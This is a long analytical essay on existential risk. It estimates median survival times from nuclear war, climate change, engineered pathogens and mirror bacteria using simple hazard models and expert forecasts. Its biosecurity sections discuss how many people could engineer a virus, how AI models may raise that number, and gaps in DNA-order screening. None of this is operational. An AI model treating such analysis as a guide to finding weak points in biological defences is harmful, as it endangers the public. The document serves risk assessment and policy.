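The smallest of these wars is fought with bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, and cuts the calories from the main crops by 7 per cent over the first five years. The largest war cuts them by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

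According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, existing studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet severely, but they conflict over whether that much would get there. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere and spread around the world, which supports the mechanism. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest case in the table, and modern cities may burn differently from forests. The National Academies list many unknowns, including how much of a city would burn, whether the blast would put out fires or start more of them, and how much soot would be washed out by rain on the way up.

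Ross also notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to find little. Writing for an arms-control magazine, he is harder on the weapons laboratories, whose sponsors would prefer that a nuclear war not cause famine in the country that starts it. But he accepts that some of the laboratory scientists' criticism is fair. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, the first UN study of the question since 1988.

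The size of the war matters as much as the physics. The National Academies think a country is more likely to use around half of its arsenal than all of it, and their large-scale scenario has 2,000 warheads. The 4,400 warheads in the table's last row are more than twice that number, and more than the world's nuclear powers had deployed in total in January 2026. The review included no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout, so it doesn't provide a lower figure to replace the 5 billion. On this evidence, a 50% chance of severe cooling after a large war would be a defensible guess.

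### Whether the survivors would recover

Even the worst case in the table leaves about a billion people with enough to eat, roughly the world's population in 1800. In that case, Australia could still feed itself, mostly on wheat, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though both would probably receive many refugees. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and Scouras says it is not an existential risk at all.

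That seems too strong. A billion hungry survivors in broken countries could then suffer epidemics and further wars, and ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that a nuclear war would badly weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. People might also survive but never rebuild an industrial society. Survivors would have libraries and refined metals from the ruins, and people in several parts of the world independently invented farming with much less. But people have already extracted most of the easily reached coal and oil, and nobody has industrialised without it.

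There are only poor historical comparisons for recovery from a global collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that the epidemics that followed European colonists killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The peoples survived, but many of their states fell. Because the colonists were conquering them at the same time, it's hard to know how they would have recovered if left alone. After a global collapse, there would be no outsiders to conquer the survivors or help them. The chance of no recovery is therefore the weakest step in the argument, and someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 10 per cent have almost no shared evidence that could settle their disagreement.

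### Multiplying the links

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and 1 per cent of such wars lead to extinction or permanent collapse. The existential risk is then 1 in 10,000 a year, which gives a median survival time of about 6,900 years.

The second of those numbers, 1 per cent, is the product of three probabilities. If a third of nuclear wars become large and half of the large ones cause severe cooling, then the chance that humanity never recovers from the cold and famine must be 6 per cent to give 1 per cent overall. This looks somewhat high, given how many people survive even in the worst of the simulations, but it is hardly absurd.

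| Chance of war per year | Chance that a war proves existential | Existential risk per year | Median survival time | Years to use up a 1 per cent budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 10 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 690,000 | 10,000 |

A tenfold change in either the yearly chance of nuclear war or the chance that such a war proves existential changes the estimate tenfold, but the evidence constrains the first more tightly. If the yearly chance of war were 10 per cent, there would have been only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of going 81 years without one, so the table leaves out that rate. There is no comparable evidence against a higher chance that a war would prove existential.

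Combining the expert median for a war that kills 10 million people with the same 1 per cent gives an annual risk of about 1 in 40,000, which leaves humanity a median of 28,000 years. The superforecasters' figure gives a median of nearly 140,000 years. An estimate of less than a thousand years from nuclear risk alone requires quite pessimistic assumptions about recovery.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

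At the start of 2026, the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads, including 4,012 on missiles or at bases with aircraft, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The total has fallen by more than four-fifths from its peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s, but most of the warheads eliminated recently had already been retired and were awaiting dismantlement. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other state.

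New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time running. A year earlier, India had attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Both countries then took steps to avoid escalation, so the episode can be read as evidence for or against deterrence, though SIPRI sees it as a challenge to deterrence.

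Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping made the latest attempt to ease tensions on 19 November 2026, when they issued the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (White House, 2026) in Shenzhen. It repeats the principle Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises talks on nuclear risks. It contains no timetable and no arms cuts, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) notes that it also leaves out Ukraine, Taiwan and the rival American and Iranian blockades around the Strait of Hormuz.

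The 1985 statement helped prepare the way for treaties in 1987 and 1991, so the declaration may yet matter. For now, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China insists that the United States and Russia make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits. The summit would probably not change the forecasts of the experts questioned in 2024 either, since a summit between adversaries was one of the events that left their median forecast unchanged.

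### Extreme climate change

Climate change grows more dangerous for as long as emissions continue, so its yearly chance of disaster isn't fixed. Warming depends on how much carbon dioxide has built up in the air. It would roughly stop once people stopped adding more, and the danger would then level off.

The amount of warming depends heavily on climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in temperature when carbon dioxide doubles. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the UN's climate panel considers 2.5 to 4 degrees the likely range, meaning a probability of at least two in three. Warming could therefore be greater than this range implies, and thawing permafrost or other feedbacks could raise it further. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 assessment projected about 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100 under current policies.

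Warming would be much worse if the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans broke up. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a model in which this adds a further 8 degrees once carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, though the modellers stress the uncertainties. That is a little over two doublings of the pre-industrial level of 280, so if each doubling adds 3 degrees, the world would already be about 6.6 degrees warmer before the clouds broke up. The present level is about 430 and rises by roughly 3 a year. At that pace it would take nearly three centuries to reach 1,300, which leaves a good deal of time to cut emissions.

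Enough warming would make some places too hot to live in. People cannot shed body heat when the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, stays above about 35°C. Sherwood and Huber calculated in 2010 that about 7°C of global warming would begin to create these conditions in some regions, and that 11 or 12°C would extend them to the places where most people now live. Even then, the far north, the far south and high ground would remain cool enough to live in, so heat alone would not cause extinction.

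This is roughly why Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts their view with *Climate Endgame* (2022), in which Kemp and colleagues call the worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored" and argue that warming could make other global threats worse. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Ord and MacAskill are judging direct extinction, while Kemp and colleagues are mostly objecting that few people have studied the extreme cases or the indirect effects. Kemp and colleagues are right that a lack of studies isn't evidence of safety, but nor is it evidence of danger, and nobody has yet described a convincing way that warming alone could kill everyone.

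The literature that ÓhÉigeartaigh surveys includes growing doubt that species loss threatens human existence, except in unlikely circumstances such as the loss of 90 per cent of biodiversity. He expects environmental damage to make civilisation less resilient rather than to end it.

The effect of climate change on conflict can at least be included in the calculation of nuclear risk. As an invented example, if failed harvests, migration and disputes over water raised the chance of nuclear war by a fifth, from 1 per cent a year to 1.2, and each war had a 1 per cent chance of proving existential, the median time to an existential catastrophe from nuclear war would fall from 6,900 years to about 5,800. This would add about 0.2 percentage points of existential risk over a century, which may well be more than the direct effects of warming add. Forecasts of war up to 2045 presumably include some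 of this increase already, since forecasters have to consider what might cause a war.

### Whether a collapse uses up the time

At 1 per cent a year, humanity would go through about 69 nuclear wars in the worked example's 6,900 years and recover from nearly all of them. This is a poor basis for planning, because the first war would change everything the calculation holds fixed, including the number of weapons, the number of countries that own them and anyone's willingness to use them.

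Experts put the chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people at 0.25 per cent a year, which implies a median wait of about 280 years. The chance of such a war during a 20-year delay to advanced AI, as in *A Narrow Path*, would be 5 per cent. If 1 per cent of such wars proved existential, the existential risk from nuclear war during the delay would be only 0.05 per cent.

A collapse might not use up much of humanity's time, because most human-made risk would disappear along with industry. Survivors would be unable to build missiles, for example. They would also be unable to watch for asteroids or make vaccines, and natural hazards would continue. At the previous section's ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year, three centuries of collapse would add about 0.3 percentage points to the total risk of extinction, assuming that scattered survivors are no more vulnerable than the early humans on whom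 that figure is based.

On that view, a collapse mostly pauses the period of risk. It would still be a disaster for efforts to make humanity safe, because the institutions that had learned to manage these dangers would be gone, while the knowledge of how to make the weapons might survive. People who rebuilt would probably face the same risks again, and the time available for reducing them would start over, with less fuel in the ground and no guarantee of better politics.

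### What arms reduction and resilient food could change

Williams and colleagues asked their participants about six policies. The favourites were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and reviews by each state of how its weapons might go off by accident or mistake. The median expert expected the network to cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 per cent and the reviews to cut it by 20 per cent. The experts expected all six policies together to halve the risk, while the superforecasters expected a 42 per cent reduction. In the worked example, halving the chance of war extends the median to about 13,900 years and makes a 1 per cent budget last 200 years instead of 100.

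The experts gave the network only a 15 per cent chance of adoption, or 25 per cent if somebody spent 500 million dollars promoting it. Kang reports that Xi proposed something similar at Shenzhen for three of the nine countries, with a crisis-communication mechanism and regular high-level meetings. If the proposal survives the follow-up talks, it could do more good than the declaration.

Cutting arsenals acts on a later link in the chain by limiting how much soot a war could produce. The cuts would have to be deep, since in the simulations by Xia's team, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons leave 2.5 billion people without food, and the former New START limits allowed the two sides over 3,000 strategic warheads between them. Scouras notes that we often don't know whether measures such as reducing arsenals would lower or raise the overall risk. Smaller arsenals might weaken deterrence or lead one side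 to believe that a first strike could succeed. A cut that halves the chance that a war leads to an existential outcome is worth making unless it doubles the chance of war. Few supporters of deterrence would claim that moderate cuts have so large an effect, but the question is harder to settle for very deep cuts.

The remaining way to intervene is through food. In the most favourable case Xia's team considered, people eat all the crops now fed to livestock, waste nothing and share food equally across the world, which leaves enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. With 150 million tonnes and no trade, most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive to the end of the second year, however well they shared their food.

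After a war of that size, survivors would need resilient foods, which need little sunlight or tolerate cold, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood, or protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Most of these depend on factories and trade that the war might have destroyed, so preparations would have to be made before the war. The same preparations would help after a major volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, and do not require rival governments to trust each other. Halving the chance that a war becomes an existential catastrophe would add as many years to the median as halving the chance of war, though it would not prevent deaths from the bombs themselves.

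## Engineered pathogens and the number of people able to make them

Only nine governments can start a nuclear war, but biotechnology could eventually give many thousands of people comparable destructive power, because its tools are fairly cheap and a contagious disease spreads by itself. Sotos (2018) modelled this risk in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* and concluded that civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries. Most estimates based on past attacks and accidents are hundreds of thousands of years or more. The estimates differ over how many people could cause such a catastrophe, how often one of them would try, and how often an attempt would succeed.

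### A lifetime from two numbers

In Sotos's model, E is the number of actors (people, groups or governments) who each have the means to end civilisation. P is the chance per year that any one of them uses it, on purpose or by accident. The actors behave independently, and the first use is always fatal. The chance that civilisation is still there after y years is then

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

For small P, the hazard rate is therefore about E × P, which gives

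median survival time ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

For humanity's median survival time to be at least 1,000 years, the number of people able to make such a pathogen, multiplied by each person's yearly chance of using it, must be no more than 0.0007. Each person's chance can be as high as 1 in 2,900 per year if two people are able to make one, but must be less than one in a billion if a million people are.

Sotos estimated E by searching PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on "genetic techniques" published between 2008 and 2015. After he removed letters, news items and similar items, 585,004 papers remained, with about 1.56 million different author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers. Sotos uses such counts as a stand-in for the number of people who could exploit some future genetic technique for ending civilisation.

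Nobody has a comparable count for P. The table shows what follows from 180,000 actors and a range of guesses.

| Chance per actor per year | Median survival time | Time to use up a 1 per cent budget | Median if E grows by 2 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4 years | 20 days | 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 7 months | 29 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 years | 5.6 years | 110 years |
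| 1 in a billion | 3,900 years | 56 years | 220 years |

Sotos's estimate of decades to centuries matches the two middle rows. He considers the values of P behind it optimistic, but they are guesses, and changing P accounts for the entire range from 4 to 3,900 years.

The last column matters most for anyone who hopes that P is tiny. Danger in the model depends on the total number of actor-years. If E grows at a rate r, the exposure that would take y years at a constant E builds up in ln(1 + ry)/r years. Growth of 2 per cent a year therefore shortens 3,900 years to about 220. By then there would be 14 million capable people, so the formula cannot hold indefinitely, and Sotos calls unlimited growth nonsensical over long periods.

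The number of people able to make engineered pathogens seems likely to grow somewhat. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) cites a book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, more than access to materials. That obstacle may be shrinking. Automated laboratories that customers use remotely are removing the need for years of hands-on training, according to *Risky Business*, a survey of trends by NTI, an American security charity. In Sotos's own worst case, the world's hospitals one day employ a million people to write genetic treatments for individual patients, and P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the total risk under 1 per cent for even ten years.

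An earlier model by the mathematician Cooper seems far more hopeful. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) argues that spacefaring civilisations destroy themselves when someone designs a pathogen to kill everyone, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of them. According to Sotos, Cooper modelled a population of 10 billion, growing by 2 per cent a year, in which each person has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of releasing an agent that kills about half of humanity. Extinction, defined as a population below 4,000, took 8,000 years on average.

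Taken literally, those figures are bleak, because they imply a thousand releases in the first year. The population would collapse to roughly 300,000 people, at which point releases would be rare enough, at about one every 35 years, for births to make up the losses. It would stay near that size for nearly all of the 8,000 years. With the same E and P, and Sotos's rule that the first use ends civilisation, the median survival time would be about six hours.

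### Who could do it

Sotos counts an actor in E only if it can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on a scale that ends civilisation. By that standard, E for biology may well be zero today. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) report in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that no known disease combines extreme contagiousness, near-certain death, resistance to treatment and worldwide reach, although most of these traits have appeared individually in different diseases.

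Someone who has published five papers on genetic techniques can do genetics, but may not be able to engineer a pathogen. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish such papers, and describes those who publish them as a reservoir of skill that a few new discoveries might make dangerous. His conclusion that the time left is short therefore depends on such a discovery being made and on most trained people being able to use it.

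A more recent estimate gives a similar number for a lesser ability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus, alone or in a very small group, without being caught first, with a 90 per cent range of 23,000 to 405,000. Righetti started from the numbers of people with different levels of training, guessed what share of each group could do the laboratory work, and subtracted those whom the police or other safeguards would stop. His central estimate for the resulting epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, far fewer than would end civilisation.

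Past programmes suggest that trained scientists are less able to make effective biological weapons than their qualifications imply. The Soviet Union at one point employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes a specialist who judged that in 20 years they never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had several thousand members, including trained chemists and biologists, but failed to make a working anthrax weapon. Both cases are decades old, though, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

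### Who would try, and whether it would work

The closest thing to a measurement of P comes from the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent them. One attack by a trained biologist in 25 years, among roughly 180,000 such people, is a rate of about 2 in 10 million per person per year. Righetti's estimate for biologists with laboratory doctorates is similar, with a yearly chance of about 3 in 10 million that such a person tries to make a virus for an attack. For people with little scientific training, he estimates 1 in 100 million. The anthrax rate and Righetti's estimate for biologists are hardly independent, since there are so few historical cases to learn from.

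At 2 in 10 million, Sotos's formula gives a median of less than 20 years. That would be right only if every attacker had both the desire and the ability to end civilisation. The sender of the anthrax letters evidently had neither. People who want to kill everyone are rarer than other would-be killers, though nobody knows how much rarer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Aum Shinrikyo as a group that sought human extinction. They also cite R.I.S.E., which hoped to kill most of humanity to protect nature. Thorstad disputes the Aum example, which is one of the best known, and says the group did not want to destroy humanity.

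An average can also mislead, because a few people may pose most of the risk. Suppose that 179,999 of the actors would never release such a pathogen, and one has a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year. The average, P, is then only 1 in 18 million, but the median survival time is 69 years. In that case, vetting the staff of a few laboratories might reduce the danger more than making the typical biologist slightly more responsible.

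Sotos says that any spread in P around its average shortens survival, so his figures are a best case for a given average. This is true of differences between people, though the effect is negligible when each person's chance is small, but it is wrong for uncertainty about P itself. If P is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion, its average is about one in 2 million, and using that average alone gives a median survival of about 8 years. The correct median is about 29 years, because there is a 50% chance that P is one in a billion, which would mean hardly any danger.

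Assuming that actors behave independently could overstate or understate the risk. A project that needs ten people also needs all ten to stay willing and keep quiet, which makes it much less likely than ten separate decisions would suggest. But one attack could inspire imitators, and one government's programme could lead its rivals to start their own. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that historians count seven state programmes before 1945 and nine between 1945 and 1994, and they think the logic of deterrence could lead states to revive them. Bridget Williams reports that many participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament doubted this, because a weapon that cannot be aimed is of little use to a state with bombs and missiles.

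Sotos's assumption that every release ends civilisation shortens the estimated lifetimes more than any other assumption does. If s is the chance that a release ends civilisation, the hazard rate becomes E × P × s. With 180,000 actors, a P of one in a million and an s of one in a thousand, the median lifetime rises from 4 years to 3,900.

There are good reasons to think s is small. A disease would have to reach even remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and outlast every countermeasure. Disease has wiped out several species of amphibian, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of only one mammal species lost this way, a rat on Christmas Island. Even the Western Abenaki, who lost 98 per cent of their population in the epidemics that followed European contact, had some survivors. Someone designing a pathogen could in principle avoid some of these limits, so the record of natural diseases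 is only a partial guide.

Sotos also counts a civilisation as over when it can no longer communicate between the stars. That suits his purpose, since he too is trying to explain why the galaxy seems silent, but people could lose their radio telescopes and later rebuild them. If one such collapse in ten were permanent, the 3,900 years would become 39,000 years to an existential catastrophe, with many lesser catastrophes before it.

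### What past attacks and accidents suggest

Biological attacks have so far killed few people. A 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, lists 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. The crimes killed one person in total, and the anthrax letters were the only terrorist incident that killed anyone.

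States have done more harm with biological weapons than non-state actors have. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or may have used them. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

Accidents may be the more serious precedent. An influenza strain kept in a laboratory caused a worldwide pandemic in 1977 and 1978, and its descendants circulated for 30 years. One such pandemic in the 81 years since 1945 is a rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. The strain was mild for pandemic influenza, and laboratories are more careful now, but the case shows that P need not involve malice.

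Millett and Snyder-Beattie roughly estimated existential risk in three ways, applying one of them separately to terrorism and to war. The survey figure below assumes a constant rate from 2008 to 2100.

| Basis of the estimate | Existential risk per year | Median survival time | Years to use up a 1 per cent budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk | 1 in 4,600 | 3,200 | 46 |
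| Pandemics from research on dangerous pathogens | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 870,000 to 43 million | 12,600 to 630,000 |
| Deaths in past terrorist attacks, extrapolated | 1 in 710,000 | 500,000 | 7,200 |
| Deaths in past wars, extrapolated | 1 in 2 million | 1.4 million | 20,000 |

The top row is opinion from an informal survey of conference attendees, whose median estimate was a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. People who attend such conferences are probably more worried than most.

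For the research estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started with Gryphon's range for the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident starts a pandemic, 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research is American. This gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. They also assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would be existential, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary and excessively conservative. If the figure were 1 in 100, the median time until an existential pandemic would be 8,700 to 430,000 years.

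The extrapolations rely on a pattern called a power law. In past chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that killed ten times as many people were about three times rarer. If that pattern held at every scale, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one attack happens each year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale lead to extinction. The largest attacks in the data caused thousands of casualties, so the pattern has to hold across another six powers of ten. Over that range, biology might well limit how many people an attack can kill, or remove a limit that applies to smaller attacks.

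They also warn that estimates based on history leave out the main source of future danger, technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build. Sotos gets short lifetimes because he assumes this technology has spread, while their longer estimates are for a future that resembles the past.

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks even the historical estimates lack credible support. He mainly criticizes Toby Ord, who estimates a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within about a century. At a constant rate, the median time until such a catastrophe would be about 2,000 years. In Sotos's terms, this is equivalent to 180,000 actors each having a yearly probability P of about 2 in a billion of causing one.

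According to Thorstad, Ord lists alarming facts that nobody disputes, such as laboratory escapes and Soviet stockpiles, without showing how any of them leads to an existential catastrophe. The worst case in Gryphon's thousand-page assessment is 80 million deaths. Thorstad also points to defences that worked against COVID-19, citing an estimate that restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province cut cases there by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020.

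He is right that Ord's published argument doesn't support an estimate as high as 1 in 30. But much of his own evidence concerns what amateurs and terrorists could do with the biology of the past, and one reader pointed out that biology in 2085 may be very different. He also describes scepticism as the view of most experts, based on fairly few papers and panels.

The dispute is also hard to judge because people who believe they know a plausible route to catastrophe have a strong reason not to publish it. According to Williams, the organisers of the 2022 tournament kept questions about extinction from pathogens out of its main discussions for this reason. Thorstad complains that he struggled to get anyone to tell him what the threat is supposed to be. This silence would be likely whether or not a good argument exists, so it is weak evidence for either side. An outsider can reasonably believe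 that the risk is well below 1 in 30 a century, but not with much confidence.

### How much of the risk comes from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) separates the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would exist without AI from the risk that AI adds. Only the first is relevant if advanced AI is never built. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause, through an accident or an attack, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

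The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when the same experts supposed that AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. On those figures, four-fifths of the risk in a world with such AI comes from the AI. The 0.3 per cent also includes a little risk from AI, because it allows for some chance that models would improve by 2028, though most participants expected the relevant abilities to arrive only after 2030.

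By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists on the test. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecasts would now put the risk at around 1.5 per cent a year. Yet a later survey of 77 forecasters again produced a median of 0.3 per cent, with a slightly broader definition of the outbreak (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Different people took part, but forecasters seem to have been less impressed by success on a written test once it had happened.

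The second survey accompanied a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to virology, with all the materials provided. The three main tasks were completed by 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet and 5.2 per cent of those who could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the tasks, and the virologists' forecasts were the furthest off. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median probability for the outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

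The trial is also relevant to Sotos's use of authorship, because it shows that people can have access to knowledge and still lack practical skill. But the participants were novices, and the models dated from the summer of 2025 and were much less capable than today's. The forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, they would put the yearly risk at 0.7 per cent.

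Righetti's calculation shows how AI affects E. He supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people then rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic rises by a somewhat smaller factor, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists are. His 90 per cent range for the risk with AI is 0.15 to 13 per cent, so its lower end is no higher than his estimate of the risk without AI.

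These are risks of an epidemic, and very few epidemics would be existential. If 1 in 1,000 were, the median survival time would be about 230,000 years at the institute's baseline of 0.3 per cent and 46,000 years at 1.5 per cent. The lower risk would be the right starting point for the simple-tools world. In the frozen world, the risk would lie between the two, depending on how well companies guard their models. No AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) notes, so the evidence for any figure in that range is thin.

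### What defences could change, and how quickly

Sotos treats E, the number of people who can end civilisation, as depending on the balance between attack and defence, so anything that makes attacks fail reduces it. Deterring those people or preventing accidents reduces P. Cutting either E or P to a tenth makes the median ten times as long.

Companies that make synthetic DNA reduce E by screening orders. They check who is ordering and whether the order matches anything dangerous, so skill alone is no longer enough. Ord estimates that companies screen about 80 per cent of orders, a figure Thorstad repeats. A careful attacker would look for a company that doesn't check, so the remaining fifth matters a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, which raised their estimate of the yearly risk to 1.25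 per cent. They estimated that compulsory screening in the major economies, together with strong safeguards on AI models, would bring it back down to 0.4 per cent.

A law requiring DNA orders to be screened could take effect within a few years. It would need updating as machines that make DNA become small and cheap enough for a laboratory to own, because an attacker who has one would not need to order DNA.

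Detection helps after a pathogen has been released. Most medical tests check for a particular microbe, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie favour "pathogen-blind" methods, which read whatever genetic material is in a sample and can reveal an unknown infection before anyone has symptoms. This would be especially valuable against a disease with a long incubation period, which could otherwise spread widely before any doctor noticed. The technology exists, and a basic network covering airports and city sewage could probably be running within five years if governments paid for it.

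An early warning helps only if people can act on it in time. Sotos lists the steps: identify the agent, then develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was a record, but the virus had already reached nearly every country.

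Protective equipment can fill this gap because it works against any airborne microbe, including one that nobody has identified. A good reusable respirator filters out nearly all airborne particles and lasts for months. A stockpile large enough for the people who run power stations, water systems, farms and hospitals would keep a society going while others stayed at home. Factories could fill it in a few years. It would be harder to ensure that the respirators fit and that people will go to work in them during a lethal pandemic.

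Air disinfection requires less effort from individuals. Better ventilation and filters remove microbes from indoor air, and ultraviolet lamps kill them. Far-UVC lamps, which use a shorter wavelength, seem much safer for skin and eyes than older kinds, so they could run in occupied rooms. Researchers are still studying their long-term effects and the ozone they produce. Equipping hospitals and transport hubs might take five to ten years. Covering most shared buildings would probably take decades if owners replace equipment at the usual pace.

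These general defences partly answer Sotos's main argument for pessimism. He imagines a million possible attacks, each needing its own countermeasure, so that defenders never catch up. This is a serious problem for vaccines and drugs, but an air filter doesn't need a new design for each virus. It would do nothing against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

Ordinary public health measures would help less against the worst cases. The World Bank estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards would cost 1.9 to 3.4 billion dollars a year for five years and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that this would reduce existential risk by only 1 per cent, since somebody who wanted to kill everyone would design a disease that hospitals could not stop.

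Measures that reduce P are often cheaper. They include safer laboratories, staff checks, police work and a stronger taboo against biological weapons. In 2017, the treaty that bans these weapons had a support unit of three people that cost less than a million dollars a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about 77 million dollars. The biological weapons treaty has no effective way to check whether its members comply.

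Whether all this would be fast enough depends on how E changes in the meantime. Sotos suggests comparing the time a defence takes with the time it takes for the total risk to reach 1 per cent. With 10,000 capable actors and a P of 1 in 10 million, the risk reaches 1 per cent in ten years, and it would be about 2 per cent by the time a 20-year programme finished. If defences cut the hazard tenfold over those 20 years while the number of capable people grew by 2 per cent a year, the hazard would still fall to about 15 per cent of its starting level. But an elevenfold jump in E, like the one Righetti expects from capable AI without new safeguards, would cancel the entire gain.

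## Technologies that do not exist yet: mirror bacteria, nanotechnology and the unforeseen

Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens at least have a record of wars avoided, accidents and attacks. An invention that nobody has made has no record. Much of its danger is also a transition risk, which a constant yearly rate describes badly. A better estimate has two parts. If F(t) is the chance that the technology has arrived by year t, and c is the chance that its arrival ends in an existential catastrophe, the accumulated risk is

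R(t) = F(t) × c

Suppose a technology has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years and, if it does, a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. By year 30 it has added 1 percentage point to the total risk, which uses up a 1 per cent risk budget on its own. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent, it adds 0.2 percentage points.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, so mirror bacteria will exist only if somebody makes them in a laboratory.

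In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria. They wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and fatally infects a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. Some of them had hoped to build a mirror bacterium themselves, and most had doubted that one could be very dangerous.

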